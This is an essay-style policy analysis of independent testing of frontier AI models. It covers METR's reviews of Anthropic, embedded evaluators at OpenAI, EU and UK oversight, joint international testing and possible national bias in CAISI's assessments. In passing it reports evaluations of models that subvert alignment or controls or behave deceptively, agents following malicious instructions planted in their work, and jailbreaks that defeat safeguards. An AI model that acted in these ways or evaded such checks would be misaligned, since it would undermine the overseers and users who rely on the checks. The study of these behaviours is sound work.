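METR had reached a similar verdict before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claim in Anthropic's February report that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development with catastrophic results. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because evidence gathered since the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research in key fields.

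That review also shows why it helps for testers and reviewers to work in one organisation, or at least talk to each other. Because METR had tested the model itself, it could accept the conclusion even though it rejected the argument for it.

### More access, more redactions

METR released two more publications on 5 November, after a much deeper investigation. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

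METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check whether a model has crossed such a threshold, but they have no say in where the developer sets it. Anthropic writes its own, and had revised its threshold for automated AI research since the February report.

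The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed on how much AI speeds up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but only someone who had read both versions could have known how much uncertainty it left out.

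Readers still cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is believable, because competitors would want details of how a company speeds up its research. METR was free to state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

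The October review was published in full, although Anthropic held a veto over it. The assessors had better access in November, but the published assessment left out most of their best evidence. Outsiders with more access see more information that a developer has a legitimate reason to keep confidential. The public then has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement but makes METR's independence much more important.

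### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

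The pledges were hard to put into a contract. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had sought significant control over publication. They worried that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, had set out conditions for such evaluations.

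| Arrangement | What the outsiders can see | The developer's power over what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument | The internal risk report | Veto or redact; Anthropic did neither |
| METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic | The private risk report, internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information; METR may disclose that it happened |
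| METR staff inside Anthropic, announced 15 October | Almost everything that Anthropic's own risk team can | Require narrow redactions, but no veto |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI, announced 16 November | Whatever falls within the scope agreed for each | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Anthropic's terms are more generous. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company hardware, workspace and nearly the same tools as the company's risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biological-risk specialist, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights than it gives METR.

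OpenAI's programme consists of separate projects by four assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The others are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

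NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the programme much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. An agreed scope is a weakness because the developer knows in advance where the outsiders will look. An assessor reviewing alignment tests would have no reason to examine a misuse classifier, and so would not find an eleven-month gap in it. But a narrow project can produce a definite answer, while six people with free access to a whole company may not. Transluce's six weeks had not ended by early December, so it is too soon to judge the programme by its findings.

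### What a regulator can ask

Unlike the EU's rules, all these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory has to give the AI Office any available reports from its outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain how it chose the evaluators. If it didn't use any, it has to justify that.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. It asked about developers' use of outside evaluators and monitoring after release, among other subjects. Article 91 of the Act requires each request to state the information wanted, the deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission can fine a developer for an evasive answer, whereas a private reviewer can publish a complaint if its contract allows. The Commission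 can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the developer does not choose the evaluator.

Requesting documents is only a start, because a developer could truthfully reply that an outside firm had tested its model even if the firm had only three days and no access to the logs. The useful questions are what the evaluators saw, how long they had, what they asked for and did not get, and whether the developer changed their report.

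Britain is trying to expand the supply of private AI assessors. In September 2025 the government published a roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance, meaning independent checks on whether AI systems work as they should. It planned to have a group of experts and industry bodies write a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assurers need and guidance on the information they should receive. These would be steps towards certifying assurers. An £11 million fund would support new assurance methods. The plan covers AI across the economy, so much of the work would involve systems such as a bank's lending model. It would help a frontier developer find a competent evaluator but would not require the developer to give one access.

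### Private reviewers or public inspectors?

Paying for outside checks would be much easier than finding enough people who can do them and whom the developers have not already hired. METR's work at Anthropic took a little over half a person-year and covered one of the four threats in the Risk Report. Covering all four twice a year would take about four people, and doing the same at each of the 12 companies with published safety frameworks would take about 50. If each person cost $500,000 a year, including computing, the total would be $25 million. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026.

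That shortage also causes many of the conflicts of interest. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR responded that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended and that it takes no funding from frontier developers. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

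Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges says that METR's staff have social ties to Anthropic that would disqualify an accountant from an audit, that there are too few of them, and that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The point about authority is right, and it undermines Amodei's comparison with banks. National banks in the United States pay fees that fund their federal supervisor, but they cannot choose or dismiss their examiners. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to be useful looks weaker since October, when METR published a review calling the company's evidence far from adequate. But in all three of its 2026 verdicts described here, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low, so nobody knows what would happen to its access if it told Anthropic that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

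Public inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI staff had been informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). A government that wants its own companies to win, or to punish one of them, may be a worse judge than a non-profit whose staff have friends at the company being assessed.

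Developers have some reason to worry about trusting small private organisations with confidential information. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A regulator's staff can be legally bound to secrecy, but a regulator is also a tempting target for attackers, and its officials leave for industry too. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once protects secrets, but METR would need separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody on either team could compare the two companies' safeguards from the inside.

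Private evaluators and regulators can make up for each other's limits. Private evaluators have more of the expertise and can be at a developer's offices every day, while a regulator can demand answers whether or not the developer has invited it. The evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November report would be a good case for trying this. METR has said publicly which conclusions depended on that evidence, so the AI Office would know what to ask for, and it could read the material without publishing it.

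## Who designs and runs the international tests?

The EU AI Office can demand evidence from a developer and METR can negotiate for it, but most governments can do neither. Under a common standard for frontier AI, they would rely on tests that others had designed, run on models their own experts had never examined.

One complaint about common standards is that they would be uneven. They would apply to developers rather than countries, but a Kenyan bank might still buy a model because it passed a test that left out Kiswahili and the kinds of fraud the bank's customers face. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) points to a political risk as well, arguing that if poorer countries have to fight for a voice in AI governance, they will become deeply suspicious and may not support what the others agree on.

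Kenya is the International Network's only African member, and no Latin American country belongs to it.

### Writing the test and owning the computer

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) examines who controls shared evaluations and distinguishes two kinds of authority. *Design authority* is the power to decide what to test and how. In its strongest form, it includes setting the rules, including what counts as harm and how to score it. In a weaker form, an institute contributes tasks, data or translations under rules that others have set. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computing power, data, funding and access to models that a test needs.

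Suppose a Kenyan team writes a task about breaking into a hospital in Kisumu, and a team in Singapore decides that reaching the patient records counts as success. Both teams have design authority, but the Singaporean team has the stronger kind. Whoever owns the account on which the model runs has infrastructure authority and can end the test by closing the account.

Adan and colleagues combine the two into four arrangements.

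| | Controls at least some of the infrastructure | Depends on others' infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Leads the design | "Constrained independence", such as Sunbird AI's speech tests in Uganda | "Dependent innovation", such as AfroBench, a benchmark in 64 African languages |
| Has little or no say in the design | "Execution without design", such as the EU AI Office in July 2025 | "Extractive collaboration", such as Kenya's institute in the Network's exercises |

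The EU's place in the table shows that money and legal power do not guarantee a say in how the tests are designed. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the office as one of three members that ran the hacking tests that July, but Adan and colleagues found no record that the office designed any part of them.

### Ten institutes in three exercises

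Adan and colleagues coded what each member of the Network did in its three published joint exercises. Ten members taking part in three exercises would give 30 records, but the United States missed the third exercise, which leaves 29. Seven are blank because the report on the 2024 pilot names only the three institutes that led it, so the findings rest on 22 documented roles.

| Institute | Documented roles in which it led | Documented roles in which it ran models | Documented roles in which it led or designed new parts |
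|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | None of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | None of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | None of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | None of 2 | 1 of 2 | None of 2 |
| Kenya | None of 2 | None of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | None of 2 | None of 2 | None of 2 |

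Institutes that led all or part of an exercise ran models every time. Institutes that did not lead ran models in five of their 14 documented roles.

Kenya's role grew between the February and July 2025 exercises. In the first, its staff judged the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis of them. In the second, they also wrote ten fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. Among the institutes without a leading role, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. Seah and colleagues describe how Kenya's work then spread to other languages. For the Hindi version, the Singaporean team kept a type of fraud that worried Kenyans but replaced M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service, with Airtel Money.

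Four institutes that were not leading the July exercise designed something new for it. Kenya is the only one of the four with no record of running a model. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules.

Canada has no record of running a joint exercise either. Its institute did the translation and judging for Farsi and Cantonese and helped to analyse the hacking transcripts, so a high national income does not guarantee that a country will run an exercise. But Kenya is the only member that is not a high-income economy, so comparing members reveals little about the effect of income. Canada may also have preferred other work. Its institute wrote the Network's post on what evaluators should publish, according to ISED, and the coding of joint exercises does not count that work.

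Adan and colleagues acknowledge that documents cannot show whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so "no record" does not mean that Kenya never ran a model. The researchers plan to interview the participants, which would settle both points.

### Twelve projects in Africa

To see whether the pattern extends beyond the Network, Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Two of the 12 are Kenya's contributions to the joint exercises, so the two halves of the study overlap.

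Four projects fell into the weakest group. In one, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to researchers in Barcelona, who did all the analysis in Spain on a single consumer graphics card. A shortage of computing power therefore cannot explain why the hospitals took no part in the analysis.

In five projects, Africans led the design but lacked their own infrastructure. Masakhane, an African research community, translated two English benchmarks into six African languages and tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' commercial services. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. Another benchmark, IrokoBench, relied on five short-term sources of support, each requiring a separate application. Two of the five projects were reviews that ran no models.

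The remaining three had more control. Sunbird AI used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips, and South African universities tested the SAfriSenti collection of tweets mostly on their own machines. Adan and colleagues rated only these two as highly independent. Lelapa AI, a South African company, got a lower rating because it used free credits from Microsoft, which could have withdrawn them.

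The researchers concede that the link between infrastructure and independence partly follows from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They argue that the cases also show that design authority alone never produced more than partial independence. But that result follows from the coding rules too. A project scores "partial" if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone can withdraw, which describes almost any project with design authority alone. The rating for Sunbird depends on another rule, which treats a grant as the evaluator's own money because the funder cannot take it back during the funded period.

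The study is more useful as a description than as evidence of cause and effect. None of the 12 projects documents access to a model before its release, or computing power secured beyond the project. Apart from Kenya's work with the Network, the projects concern subjects such as speech recognition and medicine rather than the hacking and weapons tests that government institutes concentrate on.

### Does the division of work affect the results?

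An unfair division of work might also produce inaccurate scores. The best evidence for this comes from the July 2025 exercise, where AI graders disagreed with human graders most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most types of task.

The Kenyan institute found that the two AI graders disagreed with its staff on about 38% and 42% of Kiswahili tasks. Its staff had passed 35% of the responses. A tester using only a grader that was wrong on 40% of tasks could have reported a pass rate from 5%, if the grader had been as strict as possible, to 75%, if all its errors had been too lenient. With errors on 15% of tasks, the range would have been 20% to 50%.

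The Network avoided this problem by basing its published pass rates on human judgements. A developer that tests dozens of languages every few weeks is much more likely to rely on AI graders. Their errors can also distort comparisons between models. On the Kiswahili fraud tasks, the AI graders disagreed with humans about 20% of the time for the stronger agent and 40 to 53% of the time for the weaker one, which often asked for more information when it should have refused.

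Adan and colleagues do not claim that the distribution of authority caused these errors, which would be harder to show. India has no institute in the Network, so Singapore handled Hindi, which fits their account. But the AI grader did worst in Japanese in the February exercise, which Japan had helped to lead. In July, the Australian team reported that one grader disagreed with humans on 65% of the data-leak tasks in Mandarin, although Australia was running models of its own. That figure is hard to reconcile with the main text of the same report, which gives 41% as that grader's highest overall rate in any language, so the ranking of languages is only approximate.

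A shortage of training data in some languages is a simpler explanation for bad graders. Authority probably matters more for who can fix them. The French institute thought the grading instructions included an unnecessary question, so it wrote its own version and tried it on a model it hosted. Kenya's institute recommended training graders for Kiswahili and paying for more fluent human judges, but someone else controlled the graders.

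Local judges also notice things that may not show up in a translated score. South Korea's institute compared judgements on the same tasks in English and Korean. The agent passed in English but failed in Korean in 50 cases, and the reverse happened in only nine. The Korean judges may have been stricter, but nobody would have known to check from the English scores alone.

### Can a few institutes test for everyone?

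*AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary on the OECD's website, suggests that countries could specialise by region or subject. This would save money and scarce staff, and it could also make results easier to compare. In the joint exercises, Singapore ran every language on the same platform, so the institutes didn't have to worry that different set-ups had caused the gaps between languages, as in the pilot's maths test.

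Specialisation is a good reason for Kenya not to copy every British hacking test, but a weaker reason for the same few institutes to run the tests each time. Staff who never run a test get little practice in spotting a broken set-up, and a second run can expose an error, as it did in the pilot. Specialisation also requires institutes to be able to rely on one another. When the White House put UK AISI behind American agencies in the queue for new models, a country that had left hacking tests to UK AISI would have had to wait too.

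Open tools weaken the objection further. Vij and colleagues report that Singapore put the prompts and scoring methods from the February exercise into Moonshot, its free testing software (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI). Both models in that exercise were open-weight, so Kenya's institute could repeat the Kiswahili test without asking anyone, provided it had a suitable computer. Adan and colleagues' finding that Kenya had no documented independence in that exercise therefore seems harsh, although being able to download a test does not give Kenya a say in what it measures.

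Open tools help less with the newest closed models. Ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated network can use a billion tokens. If a developer charged $5 per million tokens, the test would cost $5,000, which most governments could afford. But they would be testing the public version, after its release and with its safeguards on. They would still lack early access and people who know how to use it, which open tools don't provide.

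Another reply is that some dangers are the same everywhere. An attack on the Chrome browser that works in London also works in Nairobi, and instructions for making a pathogen need no local adaptation. One careful test of whether a model can produce these is more useful to most countries than ten poor ones. The argument is less convincing for safeguards, because a filter that works in English may fail in Kiswahili. That failure is a problem for Britain as well, since a criminal in London can translate a request into Kiswahili. Fraud varies far more from place to place, because criminals imitate local banks, payment services and the way officials write.

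### The cost of sharing the work

Adan and colleagues want each participant in a joint exercise to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one strand, including its scoring. Kenya's role in July 2025 partly met three of the five conditions on their checklist and fully met none.

Testers can easily get direct access to open-weight models, but giving them direct access to an unreleased closed model adds to the risk of theft. Access through the developer's own servers would reduce that risk because the weights would stay there. Testers would see only the model's inputs and outputs, which is enough for a fraud test in Kiswahili but not for studying the model's internal workings.

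If all ten members led at once, each designing 50 tasks, and the Network translated every task into eight languages, it would have 4,000 translations to check, more than three times as many as in July 2025. Taking turns would be more manageable. With two strands in each exercise, the six members that have never led could all do so within three exercises. That assumes there are more exercises, and Adan and colleagues found none published after July 2025.

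Multi-year funding would let an institute keep its staff and repeat its tests. Canada's team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, because some now fail to carry out harmful requests simply because they aren't competent enough. A single test would miss that change. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented computing power of its own. At $100,000 a year per person, including computing, a staff of ten would cost $5 million over five years, and Kenya's government has other uses for the money.

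Outside funders could pay, but testers would lose some independence. None of the support programmes that Adan and colleagues reviewed offers long-term access that renews automatically, so a tester who depends on a developer's credits has to keep asking that developer for more. In September 2026 Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic on co-operation in responsible AI and research (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). An agreement like that could lead to model access, but Kenya's institute would need freedom to publish bad results about its partner.

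A regional centre would spread the cost. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an African AI Safety Institute to carry out research and testing for the continent and train people from member countries. The institute could negotiate with developers on behalf of many governments. But unless its members shared control from the start, it could repeat the Network's division of work on a smaller scale, with one host country running the models and the others translating.

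On 27 October 2026, Eswatini's standards authority and the company AICE Africa launched a centre that plans to set up a laboratory for testing AI under African conditions, including local languages and infrastructure. The authority's director, Ncamiso Mhlanga, said that "standards bodies must be able to assess" AI as businesses and public services adopt it. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports that the centre will start by reorganising the authority's work, and that certification must wait for validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation. The two international standards it plans to draw on cover management and risk processes, so the centre will still have to find or write the tests.

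Singapore has shown how neighbouring countries can design tests together. In late 2024 its media and technology regulator and the organisation Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming exercise on harms specific to Asian languages and cultures. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says that the partner institutes developed the method together, that other countries can readily use it, and that the results helped build new benchmarks.

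Some governments would also test for different harms. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said in September that Kenya was working on an AI safety declaration with countries including Australia and Britain. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) describes a particular focus on protecting children, which was not a separate category in either of the Network's multilingual safety exercises. Those exercises also did not include Spanish or Portuguese. Latin American governments are not members, so they cannot propose these languages from within, but the Network could add both without admitting a new member, as it did with Telugu and Hindi.

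## Would a common standard be applied equally to every country's models?

Governments could share a test but apply it more strictly to a rival country's models than to those of their own companies. The American testing centre, CAISI, is the obvious place to look for this bias, because most of the leading developers are American.

### CAISSI's mandate and record

Under the task list that NIST publishes, the centre is to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary SI systems", but to search only adversaries' systems for backdoors and "malign foreign influence". Its duties on the same list include shielding American technology from foreign regulation and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". When the US Department of Commerce introduced the original 2025 list, it promised to find vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", which is more even-handed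 than the list itself.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further, directing the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and, in NIST's words, to "collaborate" with leading American developers. The centre's published assessments of named models follow the same pattern.

| Published | Models | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November and December 2024, with UK AISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; OpenAI's o1 | United States |
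| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China |
| 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | China |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China |

The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, and all six of its assessments since then are of Chinese models. In that time, UK AISI has published results for several American models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It also runs Chinese and American models on the same hacking tasks, as in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* But Britain has less temptation than the US to be lenient, because its nearest thing to a national champion, Google DeepMind, has an American owner.

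The American record is less lopsided than the table suggests, because CAISI tests American models for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking benchmark, of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2, each with a margin of error of about one point. CAISI has therefore published results for GPT-5.5, though in a report about a Chinese model. The harshest known American action against any model was the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, which is also American. According to the security company F5, the order followed research by Amazon on a way to make the model write attack code.

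### Chinese responses and Chinese tests

Chinese officials have objected to foreign restrictions in general terms. In February 2025, after several governments barred DeepSeek from official devices, a foreign ministry spokesman said China opposed overstretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology.

Chinese developers and researchers have engaged more with the tests themselves. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai reported in August 2026 that its new model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai then held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing,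 knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

Concordia AI co-hosted a workshop in Singapore in December 2024 with more than 20 specialists from over six countries. The workshop summary describes perceptions of AI risk around the world as "fundamentally compatible", though with different emphases, but warns that formal testing standards may be premature. Participants preferred to let different approaches develop and to build open sets of tests together.

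China's regulators mainly assess domestic services, because the leading American developers do not offer theirs in mainland China. Chinese researchers, however, do test foreign models. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory ran the same tests on Chinese and American models, applied the same yellow and red lines to each, and found that none had crossed a red line. This is evidence that Chinese testers can apply one scale to both countries' models, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release might not do the same.

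China also treats exports differently from domestic use. Draft export controls from October 2026 would prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict exporting technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Foreign customers could then get less than domestic ones, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June.

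### When is different treatment fair?

There are reasonable grounds for treating Chinese models differently. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party set out several in a joint report in November. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and someone can remove a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Copies also spread into other products under new names. State funds have invested in some of the developers, and the US government has put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the company.

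The safeguards on GLM-5.3 also look weak. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. In simulated tests described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got round the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques did not work on protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so someone else needs to repeat their comparison.

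Treating a foreign model differently is discriminatory rather than justified if the tester would have run different tests or published different findings had a company from its own country released the same model, with the same safeguards, in the same way. Nobody can test this directly, but outsiders can look for evidence by checking whether the tester compared the foreign model with the most similar domestic one, disclosed any differences in settings, published results that favour the foreign model, and drew only conclusions that the results support.

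By this test, open weights justify extra caution about open-weight models, including American ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but not a rule about Chinese models. F5's rankings of 31 models support the distinction. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, came fourth for capability and 24th for security, but xAI's grok-4.5, a closed American model, showed a similar gap.

State influence is a better reason to single out a country, since a government with power over a developer could demand a backdoor. But which country raises that concern depends on who is buying the models. The White House asked two American developers to keep new models from British testers, so governments such as Germany's or Kenya's have reason to ask how much influence the US government has over the models they buy.

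Confidentiality explains some of the difference in publication. Anyone can download Chinese models' weights and publish what they find, while American developers lend unreleased models under agreements. If CAISI published every weakness, developers might stop lending their models. But UK AISI also depends on developers' consent and still publishes some results. Once an American model is on sale, CAISI can test the public version and publish the results, leaving out anything it learned in confidence.

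### Two assessments compared

For its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Customers would need to know this about a model from any country. One of the American models was the open-weight gpt-oss, but NIST's summary gives no separate security results for it, so readers of the summary can't tell how much of the gap is typical of open-weight models.

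Other parts of the evaluation look more like advocacy. CAISI found one American model that cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and on that basis NIST wrote in a heading that DeepSeek costs more than "comparable U.S. models". Another test counted how often models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. There was reason to test for this, because Chinese law requires services to uphold official values, but the test could not detect other governments' narratives. CAISI later ran an expanded version on Kimi K2 Thinking, which matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A company that uses the model only in English would care mainly about the English figure.

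Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded from the DeepSeek results that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only one foreign company, so the results don't support a conclusion that would also cover Mistral's models from France.

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is much fairer. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of the company's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. For the maths problems it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5 to 10% lower. A tester trying to make the model look bad would have skipped these steps. CAISI reported that no publicly available hijacking attack had worked on GLM-5.2, and that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. It also reported that the model never refused to build an attack in ten ExploitBench tasks, and that it answered sensitive biology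 questions much more often than American models did. This time CAISI did not test for political narratives.

Every American model in the safeguards comparison was closed and had its developer's filters switched on, whereas CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results. The comparison is fair for judging which model an attacker would choose. To judge Z.ai as a developer, CAISI would also have needed to test an American open-weight model in the same way.

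The choice of models to report on is harder to defend than either set of tests. The Action Plan singles out Chinese models, so a Chinese model with poor safeguards gets a public report, while an American model with the same fault may not.

#### A check from Tokyo

A third country can help settle suspicions of bias by repeating the test. Japan AISI did this with GLM-5.3 and published the results on 30 October (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). GLM-5.3 at first scored 3.8% on ExploitBench, compared with 17.5% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. Japan AISI changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, then ran both models again.

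| Model | Japan AISI | CAISI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 52.1% | about 61% | 54.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.0% | 21.4% | None published |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6% | 38.1% | Not compared |

For GLM-5.3, CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and Japan AISI made one attempt at each, which would raise CAISI's score. The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2. CAISI scored Opus 4.8 higher than Japan AISI did, perhaps partly because CAISI had a version with the system-level safeguards switched off. Opus 4.8, the American model, leads GLM-5.2 by about 17 points in CAISI's results and 12 in Japan AISI's. This difference is a reason to ask about test settings, but it is weak evidence of favouritism.

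Japan AISI's first result also shows how easily a tester could unintentionally understate a foreign model's capabilities. Whether a score is high or low cannot by itself establish bias, because a biased tester might favor a low hacking score that makes a rival's technology look inferior or a high one that makes it look dangerous. CAISI has reported both weakness and danger in Chinese models.

### What trade law would ask

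The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade has rules against discriminatory product standards. Article 2.1 requires a government to treat imports no less favourably under its technical regulations than "like" products made at home or in any other country. Article 2.2 forbids regulations that restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate objective, and lists national security as one. Article 2.4 requires governments to base their regulations on relevant international standards where these exist and would work. Similar duties apply to testing and certification.

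WTO judges have already had to decide when a country's rules can fairly treat other countries' products differently. The United States banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but allowed menthol ones, which were mostly American. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban because both kinds attract young smokers. In 2018, after a long dispute over dolphin-safe tuna labels, the Appellate Body accepted that the United States could set stricter conditions for some fisheries because the final rules matched the risk to dolphins in each.

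The same reasoning would probably allow a government to demand more evidence for open-weight models, even if most of the affected developers were Chinese, as long as the extra demands matched a real difference in risk. A rule that named Chinese models would need a different justification.

Nobody has tested how far these rules apply to frontier AI. The agreement covers goods, not services. A closed model that customers use over the internet looks like a service, while downloaded weights are harder to classify. Services come under a separate WTO agreement, which requires a government to treat foreign and domestic suppliers equally only in the sectors it has listed, subject to any limits it has recorded there.

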